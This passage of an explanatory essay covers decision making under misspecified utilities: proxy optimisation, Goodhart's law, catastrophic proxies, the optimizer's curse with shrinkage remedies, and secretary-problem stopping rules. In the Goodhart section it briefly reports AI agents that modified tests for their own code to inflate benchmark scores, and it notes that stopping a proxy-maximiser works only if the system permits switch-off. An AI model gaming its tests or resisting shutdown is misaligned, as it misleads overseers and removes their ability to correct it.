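&\ge EU_u(a^*)-2e.
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines use the limit on the error, and the middle line holds because $\hat a$ maximises $v$. Maximising the wrong function therefore loses at most $2e$.

We must put the two functions on the same scale before measuring $e$. In the umbrella example, the walker's intended utilities were 2, 4 and 8, and her friend wrote down 0, 5 and 10. These differ by up to 2, which would allow a loss of 4. But we can multiply the friend's numbers by 0.6 and add 1.5, giving 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5. Every error is then 0.5, so the walker can lose at most 1. Her greatest loss was almost 1, so no smaller limit would be correct.

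Small errors can add up over a long series of decisions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, for ever. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is below 1. If the utility at each step is off by at most $e$, the total is off by at most $e(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=e/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent loses at most

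$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

They show that this limit is tight. With $e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. In an example with random errors, the average loss is a quarter of the limit.

The limit stays the same even if the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure, because the agent judges each rewrite by a utility function that is still nearly right. Tětek and colleagues found that an agent with the correct utility function can do worse if it chooses acts that are only nearly the best. It may accept a rewrite that does great harm in the distant future, because discounting makes that harm look small.

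### Why an omission can cost more

Suppose a ministry chooses a road by the value of the travel time saved and forgets about noise, which would cost residents between 4 and 6 million euros on every possible route. The time saved on the chosen route is worth at least as much as on any other, and its noise costs at most 2 million more, so the ministry loses at most 2 million. In general, if the omitted part of the utility simply adds to the rest, the loss is at most the difference between that part's highest and lowest values among the available outcomes.

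Then an engineer proposes a route through the town centre. It saves time worth 51 million euros, compared with 50 million for the best of the other routes, but causes noise costing 30 million. The ministry picks it for the extra million. If the best of the other routes causes noise costing 4 million, the intended utility falls from 46 million to 21 million. The utility function hasn't changed, but the new option has raised the limit on the loss from 2 million to 26 million.

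A wrong choice is likely whenever an option can score higher by sacrificing something the score leaves out. A route through the town centre is fast partly because it is planned without regard for the people living there. The more routes the engineers examine, the more likely they are to find one like this, and the ministry will choose it if it has the highest score.

### Shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this process. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the intended utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes. The machine gradually changes the state, while staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model has no uncertainty, so MEU means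 choosing the state with the highest utility.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The intended utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and can't fall below zero. The squares then add up to 100, and the total utility is 20, the highest possible. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the machine raises both to $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07, which uses up all the resources. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total utility falls to about 14.1.

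A site that starts at its best can only get worse, so suppose instead that revenue and engagement start at 3, and that the machine uses the spare resources first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
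| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the intended utility rise together, so a designer who checked the results early would be pleased. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but removes 2 units of diversity and well-being.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would not be at its maximum.

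Whether that state is worse than the starting point depends partly on how low the floors are. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The intended utility is $x+y$, the resource limit is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neth sets the floors at zero, but a lower floor for beauty would make the result much worse.

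| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

The machine would give up 100 units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, since beauty has no value in its proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for losses of this kind to have no limit. If we ignore the floors, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a certain intended utility must be compact (closed and bounded), whatever that level of utility is. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits an attribute and any level of utility, the machine will end at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, so does this guarantee.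 Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds when returns diminish so that the utility gained per unit of resources used on an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute rises.

Neth has two objections to this condition. First, the theorem doesn't show that the machine will do harm with the floors as they actually are. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2 and have floors of zero, maximising happiness raises the intended utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. We could squeeze $x+y$ into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than which. The machine would behave as before, but the theorem would no longer apply.

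He proposes a simpler condition: some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The first theorem then implies that maximising the proxy ends in a worse state than doing nothing. The condition holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, since the utility falls from 6 to 4.25. It is sufficient but not necessary. In the table for the website, the starting utility is 16, but a state with no well-being could reach 17.3 by sharing the resources equally among the other three attributes. Well-being therefore doesn't meet the condition, and neither does diversity, for the same reason. Maximising the proxy still lowers the utility to 14.1, because it drives both attributes to zero.

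Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the loss from finding the true utility function. In his example the best possible total is 6.64, so maximising happiness alone loses 2.39. Learning how to value beauty would be worthwhile if doing so reduced the total by less than that.

### Changing the proxy over time

Designers can avoid some of this harm by revising the proxy as the state changes. To decide which attributes to include, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate each one's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

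$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here $U$ is the intended utility, $C$ measures the resources used, and $s_i$ is the level of the attribute. On the website, the sensitivity equals $1/(2s_i)$, so it is highest for the scarcest attribute.

If the machine can hold the omitted attributes fixed, any rise in a suitable proxy raises the intended utility by the same amount. For example, if revenue and engagement start at 3 and the two omitted attributes stay at 5, the machine raises revenue and engagement to 5 and stops at the best possible state.

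From other starting points, the designers can reach the best state by repeatedly changing which two attributes the proxy includes. At each stage they include the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the rest fixed. Suppose the four attributes start at 7, 5, 5 and 1, for a total of 18. The proxy should then be the sum of the first and the last. With the middle two fixed, the squares of the first and last can add up to 50, so the machine moves both to 5 and the total rises to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeating this step leads to the best state whenever $U$ is concave, $C$ is convex and the compactness condition holds.

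The guarantees are weaker if the machine can change the omitted attributes. In the worst case it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes resources in this way, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is sure to help at first. The designers must then revise the proxy before the state has moved too far, so the machine has to work slowly enough for people to react in time.

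Neth objects that these methods assume the original problem is already solved. The designers must be able to measure every attribute that might enter the proxy and know the intended utility well enough to calculate sensitivities. If they could do all that, they would hardly need a proxy. Holding an attribute fixed is also difficult when nobody can measure it.

He suggests a more modest policy of maximising the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better proxy. To follow it, people need only a rough sense of whether their situation is improving. The policy doesn't guarantee a gain, because things might get worse from the start. With an AI system, it works only if the system allows people to switch it off.

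### Why past correlation is not enough

Designers often choose a proxy because it has risen and fallen with the goal in the past. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that such regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. A correlation mostly reflects common past outcomes, but maximisation picks out one outcome, which may be rare or completely new. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which the relationship between proxy and goal can fail, and argues that the harm depends on how much power goes into maximising the proxy.

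The mildest kind is regressional. When the proxy is imperfect, the highest score is usually due partly to error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies proxies that equal the goal plus a random error. Normally distributed errors do little harm. But if very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the correlation can reverse among the top scorers, so that a higher score goes with a worse result.

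Extremal failure happens when maximisation goes beyond the range in which the relationship held. A farm's records might show that crops grow better with more water, up to 40 millimetres a week. A program that maximised water would flood the field. Demski and Garrabrant think this is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal rise together without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answers from a language model. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A system that learns to treat length as a sign of quality will favour longer answers, even if they are no more informative.

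In the last kind, called adversarial, someone who knows the proxy manipulates it. A school's average test result is a fair guide to its teaching until the school is judged by it. The school then has a reason to tell its weakest pupils to stay at home on test day.

Gao and colleagues also trained a language model to score well on a proxy and compared the proxy score with a separate "gold" score that stood for the intended result. Neth notes that the curves resembled those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the intended utility rises for a while and then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to include adversarial failures, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) refers to more recent reports of AI agents that modified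 the tests for their own code to raise their benchmark scores without improving the code.

### Agreeing on almost every outcome

A designer might hope to avoid all four kinds of failure by making the proxy agree with the intended utility almost everywhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how close the agreement would have to be. It calls a proxy catastrophic if maximising it harder and harder drives the expected intended utility to its lowest possible value, whatever the starting point and method of maximisation.

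One of their examples is a program that controls two railway switches.

| Setting | Intended utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is correct for three of the four settings, but a program that maximises it will crash the trains. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a proxy could be correct for 99.9% of them and still be highest for the worst one.

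Their first theorem applies to any finite number of outcomes with utilities between 0 and 1. If people consider no outcome perfect (a utility of 1) and don't value all outcomes equally, a proxy can be catastrophic with only one wrong value. If some outcomes are perfect, and the intended utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other. If 200 of 1,000 outcomes are perfect, for example, a proxy with 200 or fewer errors can't be catastrophic, although maximising it may still lead to a mediocre result.

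The next theorem covers a continuous range of outcomes, with utilities that vary continuously and reach both 0 and 1. Suppose testers draw outcomes at random from some probability density and confirm that the proxy is within a tolerance $\alpha$ of the intended utility except with probability $\beta$. However small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, some catastrophic proxy would pass the test. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a narrow spike to the proxy at the worst outcome. The testers will almost never draw an outcome inside the spike, but a maximiser will choose one. The danger comes entirely from these rare exceptions, because if the proxy were within $\alpha$ everywhere, the $2e$ bound would limit the loss to $2\alpha$.

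Including every attribute doesn't remove the danger either. Their third result concerns proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently. If the feasible states are bounded, maximising some such proxy will bring the intended utility down to a given level or below if and only if the efficient frontier contains a point that bad. Maximising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, so designers are safe if every point on it is acceptable.

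On the website, the worst point on the frontier puts all the resources into one attribute, for a total of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others leads to a total of 10.3. Leaving out diversity and well-being leads to 14.1, so a badly weighted attribute can do more harm than two missing ones.

These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely anyone is to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spike is unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. Estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies a given training method tends to produce.

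### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a safe proxy must contain. In their model, a designer specifies a utility function over outcomes once. A highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and maximises that function. The designer's true utilities lie between −1 and 1.

One definition of catastrophe compares acting without information to maximising a utility function chosen without information. A robot with random settings will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random utility function may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Let $V_0$ be the best expected result of acting without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Let $\overline V$ be the expected result of maximising the best utility function that contains no such information,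 and let $\overline\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that result. A catastrophe is an expected result below some threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

Their main theorem states that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;d\!\left(V^\dagger,\ \overline V+\overline\sigma/2\right)$$

bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here $d(x,y)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $x$ and $y$, a measure of how different they are. The number $p$ describes how easily a capable agent can bring about a chosen outcome. For each outcome, we take the agent's chance of success if it tries, averaged over the possible environments, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. If $p$ is small, the designer can't simply name one good outcome, because it will probably be out of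 reach. The proxy must identify many alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the total would be prohibitive in practice, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. It would reach terabytes for each outcome only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

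The theorem also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one gives no information about the others. It further assumes that the designer's wishes are independent of which outcomes are attainable. A second version relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same utility, and $p$ is then the chance of reaching a group. If a capable agent could reach some group half the time, the minimum in the example would fall to less than 5 bits. The theorem would no longer rule out a short specification, but it wouldn't guarantee that a short one was safe. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much, because similar outcomes may all be out of reach in the same environments.

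Their third theorem is more encouraging. Suppose the agent maximises the proxy but is penalised for moving away from the harmless policies that give $V_0$. If some of those policies are better than others, then however little information the designer may provide, some proxy and some strength of maximisation together give a better result than $V_0$. They call this Goldilocks' Law, since the agent must maximise neither too little nor too much.

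The theorem doesn't tell a designer how strongly to maximise. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which maximisation becomes harmful, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. On the website, that point came when all four attributes reached 5, but finding it required the intended utility function, which the designers didn't have.

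## Taking estimated utilities at face value

Suppose a ministry has a utility function with no missing attributes and every weight correct. It still has to estimate how much time each road would save and how much noise it would cause, and its estimates will contain errors. Even if those errors average zero for each road, the road with the highest estimated utility will usually turn out worse than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Researchers also call it the winner's curse, after a similar problem in auctions, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost of the work.

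### Why the highest estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected utility an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true value on average, whatever that value is.

Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks an option whose estimate is too high. The other 25% of the time, both estimates are 1 too low. The chosen option's estimate is therefore 0.5 too high on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

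Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_c-\mu_c\;\ge\;V_c-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b.$$

The first step holds because $\mu_b$ is at least $\mu_c$, and the second because $V_c$ is at least $V_b$. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate for $b$ is unbiased. So the left-hand side, which is the disappointment from choosing $c$, averages zero or more.

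In Smith and Winkler's main example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. It is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. These figures scale with the standard deviation, so a ministry whose estimates are typically off by 2 million euros would overestimate the road it ranks highest among thirty equally good ones by about 4 million.

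The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then needs less luck to rank first. The next table covers three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. An error in their simulation had made the original figures too low (0.22 at a spacing of 1). Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the uncorrected figures.

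The disappointment also shrinks if the estimates share their errors. In the example with two options, both estimates might depend on the same traffic forecast, so that they are always too high or too low together. The chosen estimate is then right on average. But if one estimate is too high exactly when the other is too low, the chosen one is always 1 too high.

### Disappointment and bad choices

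An over-optimistic estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses this point. When three options are equally good, it makes no difference which one is chosen. The error matters when someone compares the option with the highest estimate to an alternative whose value they know. Suppose a company tests ten new designs, each truly 1 unit worse than its present one, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The design with the highest estimate will appear 0.54 units better than the present one on average, so the company will often switch and lose 1 unit. The post describes a similar problem in decisions that lead to further decisions. If a planner values each later choice at its highest estimate, the whole plan will look better than it is.

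*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose two options are truly worth 0 and 1, and the estimates again have a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate averages 1.20. The decision maker picks the worse option 24% of the time, so the chosen option is truly worth 0.76 on average.

- The estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.44 on average, which they call the selective winner's curse.
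- It exceeds the best option's true value by 0.20, the global winner's curse.
- The chosen option falls short of the best by 0.24, which is the expected regret.

The first figure always equals the sum of the other two. A finance department planning next year's budget should worry about the 0.44, while someone who only wants the best option should worry about the 0.24. Lowering the forecast after making the choice does not reduce the 0.24.

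### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $V$ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the average true value given the estimate is

$$\hat v=wV+(1-w)m,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

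The noisier the estimate, the smaller its weight $w$ and the closer the corrected value is to the prior mean $m$. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applies the formula to charitable projects, measured in lives saved per million dollars. The true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors have a standard deviation of 50 for well-tested projects and 200 for speculative ones. Here are three possible projects:

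| | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 250 | 50 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Project B | 220 | 50 | 0.8 | 176 |
| Project C | 500 | 200 | 0.2 | 100 |

A and B have equal noise, so shrinkage lowers both estimates without changing their order. C has the highest estimate but the lowest corrected value. In titotal's simulations with 15 projects of each kind, a speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Funding the best-looking well-tested project instead saved nearly twice as many lives on average, and choosing by corrected value saved even more.

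Shrinkage differs from risk aversion, although both can count against noisy options. In the formula, each extra life saved is worth the same. The formula also raises estimates below the prior mean, so a speculative project with an estimate of −100 gets a corrected value of −20.

If the prior is right, the correction removes the expected disappointment completely. Each corrected value is the average true value of its option given the estimates. Those estimates also determine which option the analyst picks, so learning the pick does not change that average. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the estimates that one true value might have produced. But a decision maker has a single estimate and needs the average over the true values that might have produced it, which is the expected utility that MEU requires. Someone who maximises the raw estimates is therefore not quite following MEU.

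### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to this remedy because nobody tells the analyst where to get the probability distributions. The choice matters, because if the true values of speculative projects had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, project C's weight would rise to 0.8 and its corrected value to 400, twice that of A. titotal lists several obstacles to finding the right figures. Evaluators of charities see only estimates, which mix real differences with errors. Where they have good data on real effects, there is little uncertainty to correct. Projects may share sources of error, which would make a correction that assumes independence too strong. Extreme values may also be more common than in a normal distribution.

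Refusing to choose a prior and taking an estimate at face value still means giving it a weight of 1, which is right only if the true values vary infinitely more than the errors do. A rough prior may well be closer to the truth than that assumption, though it may be further away.

Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no prior. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard deviations before its true value fell below that minimum. With a minimum of 150 lives, project A tolerates an error of (250 − 150)/50 = 2 standard deviations and C tolerates 1.75, so the analyst chooses A. With a minimum of 200, A tolerates 1 and C tolerates 1.5, so the choice is C. The analyst no longer has to judge how true values are distributed, but the choice depends on the minimum.

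Another reply is to estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* include an example. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with a number. The first label, 50, is the exact number of coins in the box. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

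The nine readings have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the highest reading shrinks from 60 to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4, so the box with exactly 50 coins is the better choice. All nine noisy boxes actually held 45 coins. The corrected value was still too high because the dice happened to raise the average reading by 3.6.

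Berman and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this approach. When there are only a few options, they give a poor estimate of how much the true values vary. The approach also lowers an option's estimated value too much when that option really is far better than the rest.

A company that runs many experiments can use its past results instead. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed such a method at Meta, which tests changes to its products by giving them to randomly chosen groups. It launches the changes with the best results, so their measured effects tend to be too large. The method sets the prior mean at zero and estimates $\tau$ from earlier experiments. For each new estimate $V$, it then replaces $\tau^2$ in the formula with

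$$\frac{V^2+\tau^2}{4}.$$

An estimate much larger than earlier effects thus widens its own prior. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the results are:

| Estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.62 |

Ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, even one so large that noise could hardly explain it, whereas the hybrid method barely changes the largest estimates. In simulations where a few true effects were extremely large, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction, while hybrid shrinkage still did better. But the hybrid method would also barely change a huge estimate caused by a fault in the data.

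Mudd and colleagues tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average gap between the first result and the second by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. The second results contain noise too, so no method could have closed the gap entirely. These reductions are good evidence that an imperfect prior can help, at least for a company with a long record of similar experiments, which a government choosing its first nuclear waste site doesn't have.

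Even a good prior doesn't correct for unreported failures. Mudd and colleagues contrast tests of many different changes, where shrinkage needs no further adjustment, with repeated tests of one change. If a team tests a useless change twenty times and reports only the successes, the average of the reported results will still be too high after each one is shrunk.

According to titotal, GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because a prior is hard to find. It relies mainly on detailed checks, which it believes already reduce the problem. It also discounts some weak evidence, for instance multiplying the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the estimate rests almost entirely on one experiment. titotal thinks a full correction on top of this discount would count the same doubt twice, but also suspects that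 when two charities have been checked equally and one remains far more uncertain, GiveWell's approach still favours the uncertain one.

### Splitting the data

Analysts can avoid priors by choosing an option with one half of their data and estimating its value with the other half. Luck in the first half then has no effect on the estimate, but the choice uses less data. In the example with true values of 0 and 1, halving the data doubles the variance of each estimate. This raises the chance of picking the worse option from 24% to 31% and the expected regret from 0.24 to 0.31.

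Berman and colleagues compared nine kinds of correction in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. No method was best for every purpose. When the treatments were equally good, the least biased forecasts came from cross-fitting, which splits the data, swaps the roles of the halves and averages the two results. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the raw estimate was accurate enough, and most corrections only added noise. The raw estimates from the full data were best throughout for choosing the better treatment, which fits the rule about equal noise, since the two groups were the same size. The best correction for forecasting depends on how far apart the treatments are, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

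Splitting the data also fails when the errors come from a faulty model instead of luck. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this with an example that we can picture as a farmer choosing a dose of fertiliser. The yield rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in yield. It predicts a yield of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so the analyst recommends that dose and the crop fails. Splitting can't help, because both halves of the data produce the same line.

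Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single dose. But they argue that real decisions often depend on many characteristics of each person, which leaves much more room for small regions where a model is badly wrong. An optimiser will favour the regions where the model's estimates are too high.

A more flexible model won't necessarily fix the problem. To stop flexible models from fitting noise, analysts usually regularise them, which means penalising large coefficients. In another of the paper's examples, an agency can send refugees to town A or town B. The refugees' results depend on a personal characteristic, such as skill, not the town. Almost all past refugees went to B, so the data barely distinguish "skill matters everywhere" from "skill matters only in B". The penalty makes the model split the effect equally between these explanations. Suppose a refugee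 of low skill would score −10 in either town. The model predicts −10 in B but −5 in A, so the agency sends the refugee to A, expecting a gain of 5 but getting none. Again, a model trained on separate data would make the same mistake.

They also built a larger simulation of refugee resettlement in the United States, with 43 locations of limited capacity. They designed it so that no way of assigning refugees could change the average employment rate. A model trained on 33,000 past cases was used to assign 1,000 new refugees, and the same model predicted a gain in employment of about 60%. Two influential studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimated gains of that size when there are none, but it doesn't show that the gains reported in those studies are false.

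An analyst can check a promised gain without a model by looking only at refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them. Giving more weight to those who were unlikely to go there makes the estimate unbiased if past assignments were random with known probabilities. But with 43 equally large locations, only about 23 refugees in 1,000 would match, so the estimate is very noisy. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to build a model that looks accurate but too little for this kind of check to contradict it.

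Their survey suggests that few researchers make such checks. Among 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 used a model to measure that improvement. Of these, 35 used the same model they had used to choose the decision. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee research teams, one team re-estimated its gains without a model.

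## Searching in sequence and deciding when to stop

The ministry had estimates for all its roads before it chose one. Someone hiring an assistant or looking for a flat often sees the options one at a time and has to decide after each whether to take it or keep looking. MEU still applies, but the value of looking further depends on what the searcher would do next. A mistake in the utility function can make the searcher stop at the wrong time as well as pick the wrong option.

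### The 37% rule

The best-known problem of this kind is the secretary problem, which Martin Gardner popularised in 1960. A recruiter interviews $n$ candidates in random order for one post. After each interview she knows only whether this candidate is the best so far. She must hire or reject on the spot, can't call anyone back, and has to take the last candidate if she gets that far. Her utility is 1 if she hires the best of all $n$ candidates and 0 otherwise.

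A candidate who isn't the best so far can't be the best overall, so she should consider only those who are. Early leaders usually get overtaken, so she should pass over the first $r$ candidates and then hire the next one who beats everybody before them. Take some later candidate, number $k$. This candidate is the best overall with probability $1/n$. The recruiter will get as far as interviewing them only if the best of the first $k-1$ was among the $r$ she passed over, which has probability $r/(k-1)$. Adding up over all the later candidates gives her chance of success:

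$$P(r)=\frac{r}{n}\sum_{k=r+1}^{n}\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With three candidates and $r=1$, her chance of hiring the best is (1/3)(1 + 1/2) = 1/2. For large $n$, the sum is close to $\ln(n/r)$. If $x$ is the fraction she passes over, her chance is about $x\ln(1/x)$, which is highest at $x=1/e$, or 37%, where it also equals $1/e$. With 100 candidates, she passes over the first 37 and hires the best one 37% of the time.

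The derivation is correct, but few employers would want its utility function, which makes the second-best of 100 candidates no better than the worst. If an agency offered the recruiter the second-best candidate for certain, she would have to refuse and continue a search that runs to the last candidate more than a third of the time.

### Valuing the candidate instead of the rank

Bearden (2006), in *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, changed only the payoff. The recruiter still learns nothing except whether each candidate is the best so far, but her utility is now the quality of the person she hires. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the best of the first $t$ candidates has an average quality of $t/(t+1)$. If she passes over the first $r$, Bearden's formula for the average quality of her hire can be rearranged as

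$$V(r)=1-\frac{r}{2n}-\frac{1}{2(r+1)}.$$

The term $r/2n$ comes almost entirely from searches that run to the end, where she has to take the last candidate, who is usually mediocre. It grows with $r$ because passing over more people makes it more likely that the best was among them. The other term, the loss from hiring someone who is the best of only a small group, shrinks as $r$ grows. The total loss is smallest when $r+1$ is about $\sqrt n$. Bearden wrote that he had no "dinner table explanation" of the square root, but this trade-off comes close to one.

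For 100 candidates, the two policies compare as follows.

| | Pass over 37 | Pass over 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring the best | 37% | 22% |
| Average quality of the hire | 0.80 | 0.905 |
| Chance of reaching the last candidate | 37% | 9% |
| Average number of interviews | 74 | 31 |

A recruiter who cares about quality but follows the 37% rule therefore loses about 0.10 in utility on average. One who needs the best candidate but passes over only the first 9 lowers her chance of getting that candidate by 15 percentage points. *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem* (Seong, 2025) likewise found in simulations that the classical rule stops after about 75 of 100 candidates, and neither utility function subtracts anything for those interviews.

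Quality need not be the exact utility for the cutoff to be early. Zhao (2017), in *An Asymptotic Analysis on Generalized Secretary Problem*, let utility be any decreasing function of a candidate's relative rank, from 0 for the very best to 1 for the worst. If the function is bounded and doesn't fall too steeply near the top, the best cutoff grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. For large $n$ it is at most about

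$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,n}{\hat w}},$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope near the top and $\hat w$ is the average amount by which a random candidate falls short of the best. Suppose an employer's utility drops steadily from 1 to 0 over the top 5% of candidates and is 0 for everyone else. Then $L$ is 20 and $\hat w$ is 0.975. With 10,000 candidates, even this demanding employer should pass over no more than about 450, compared with 3,679 under the 37% rule.

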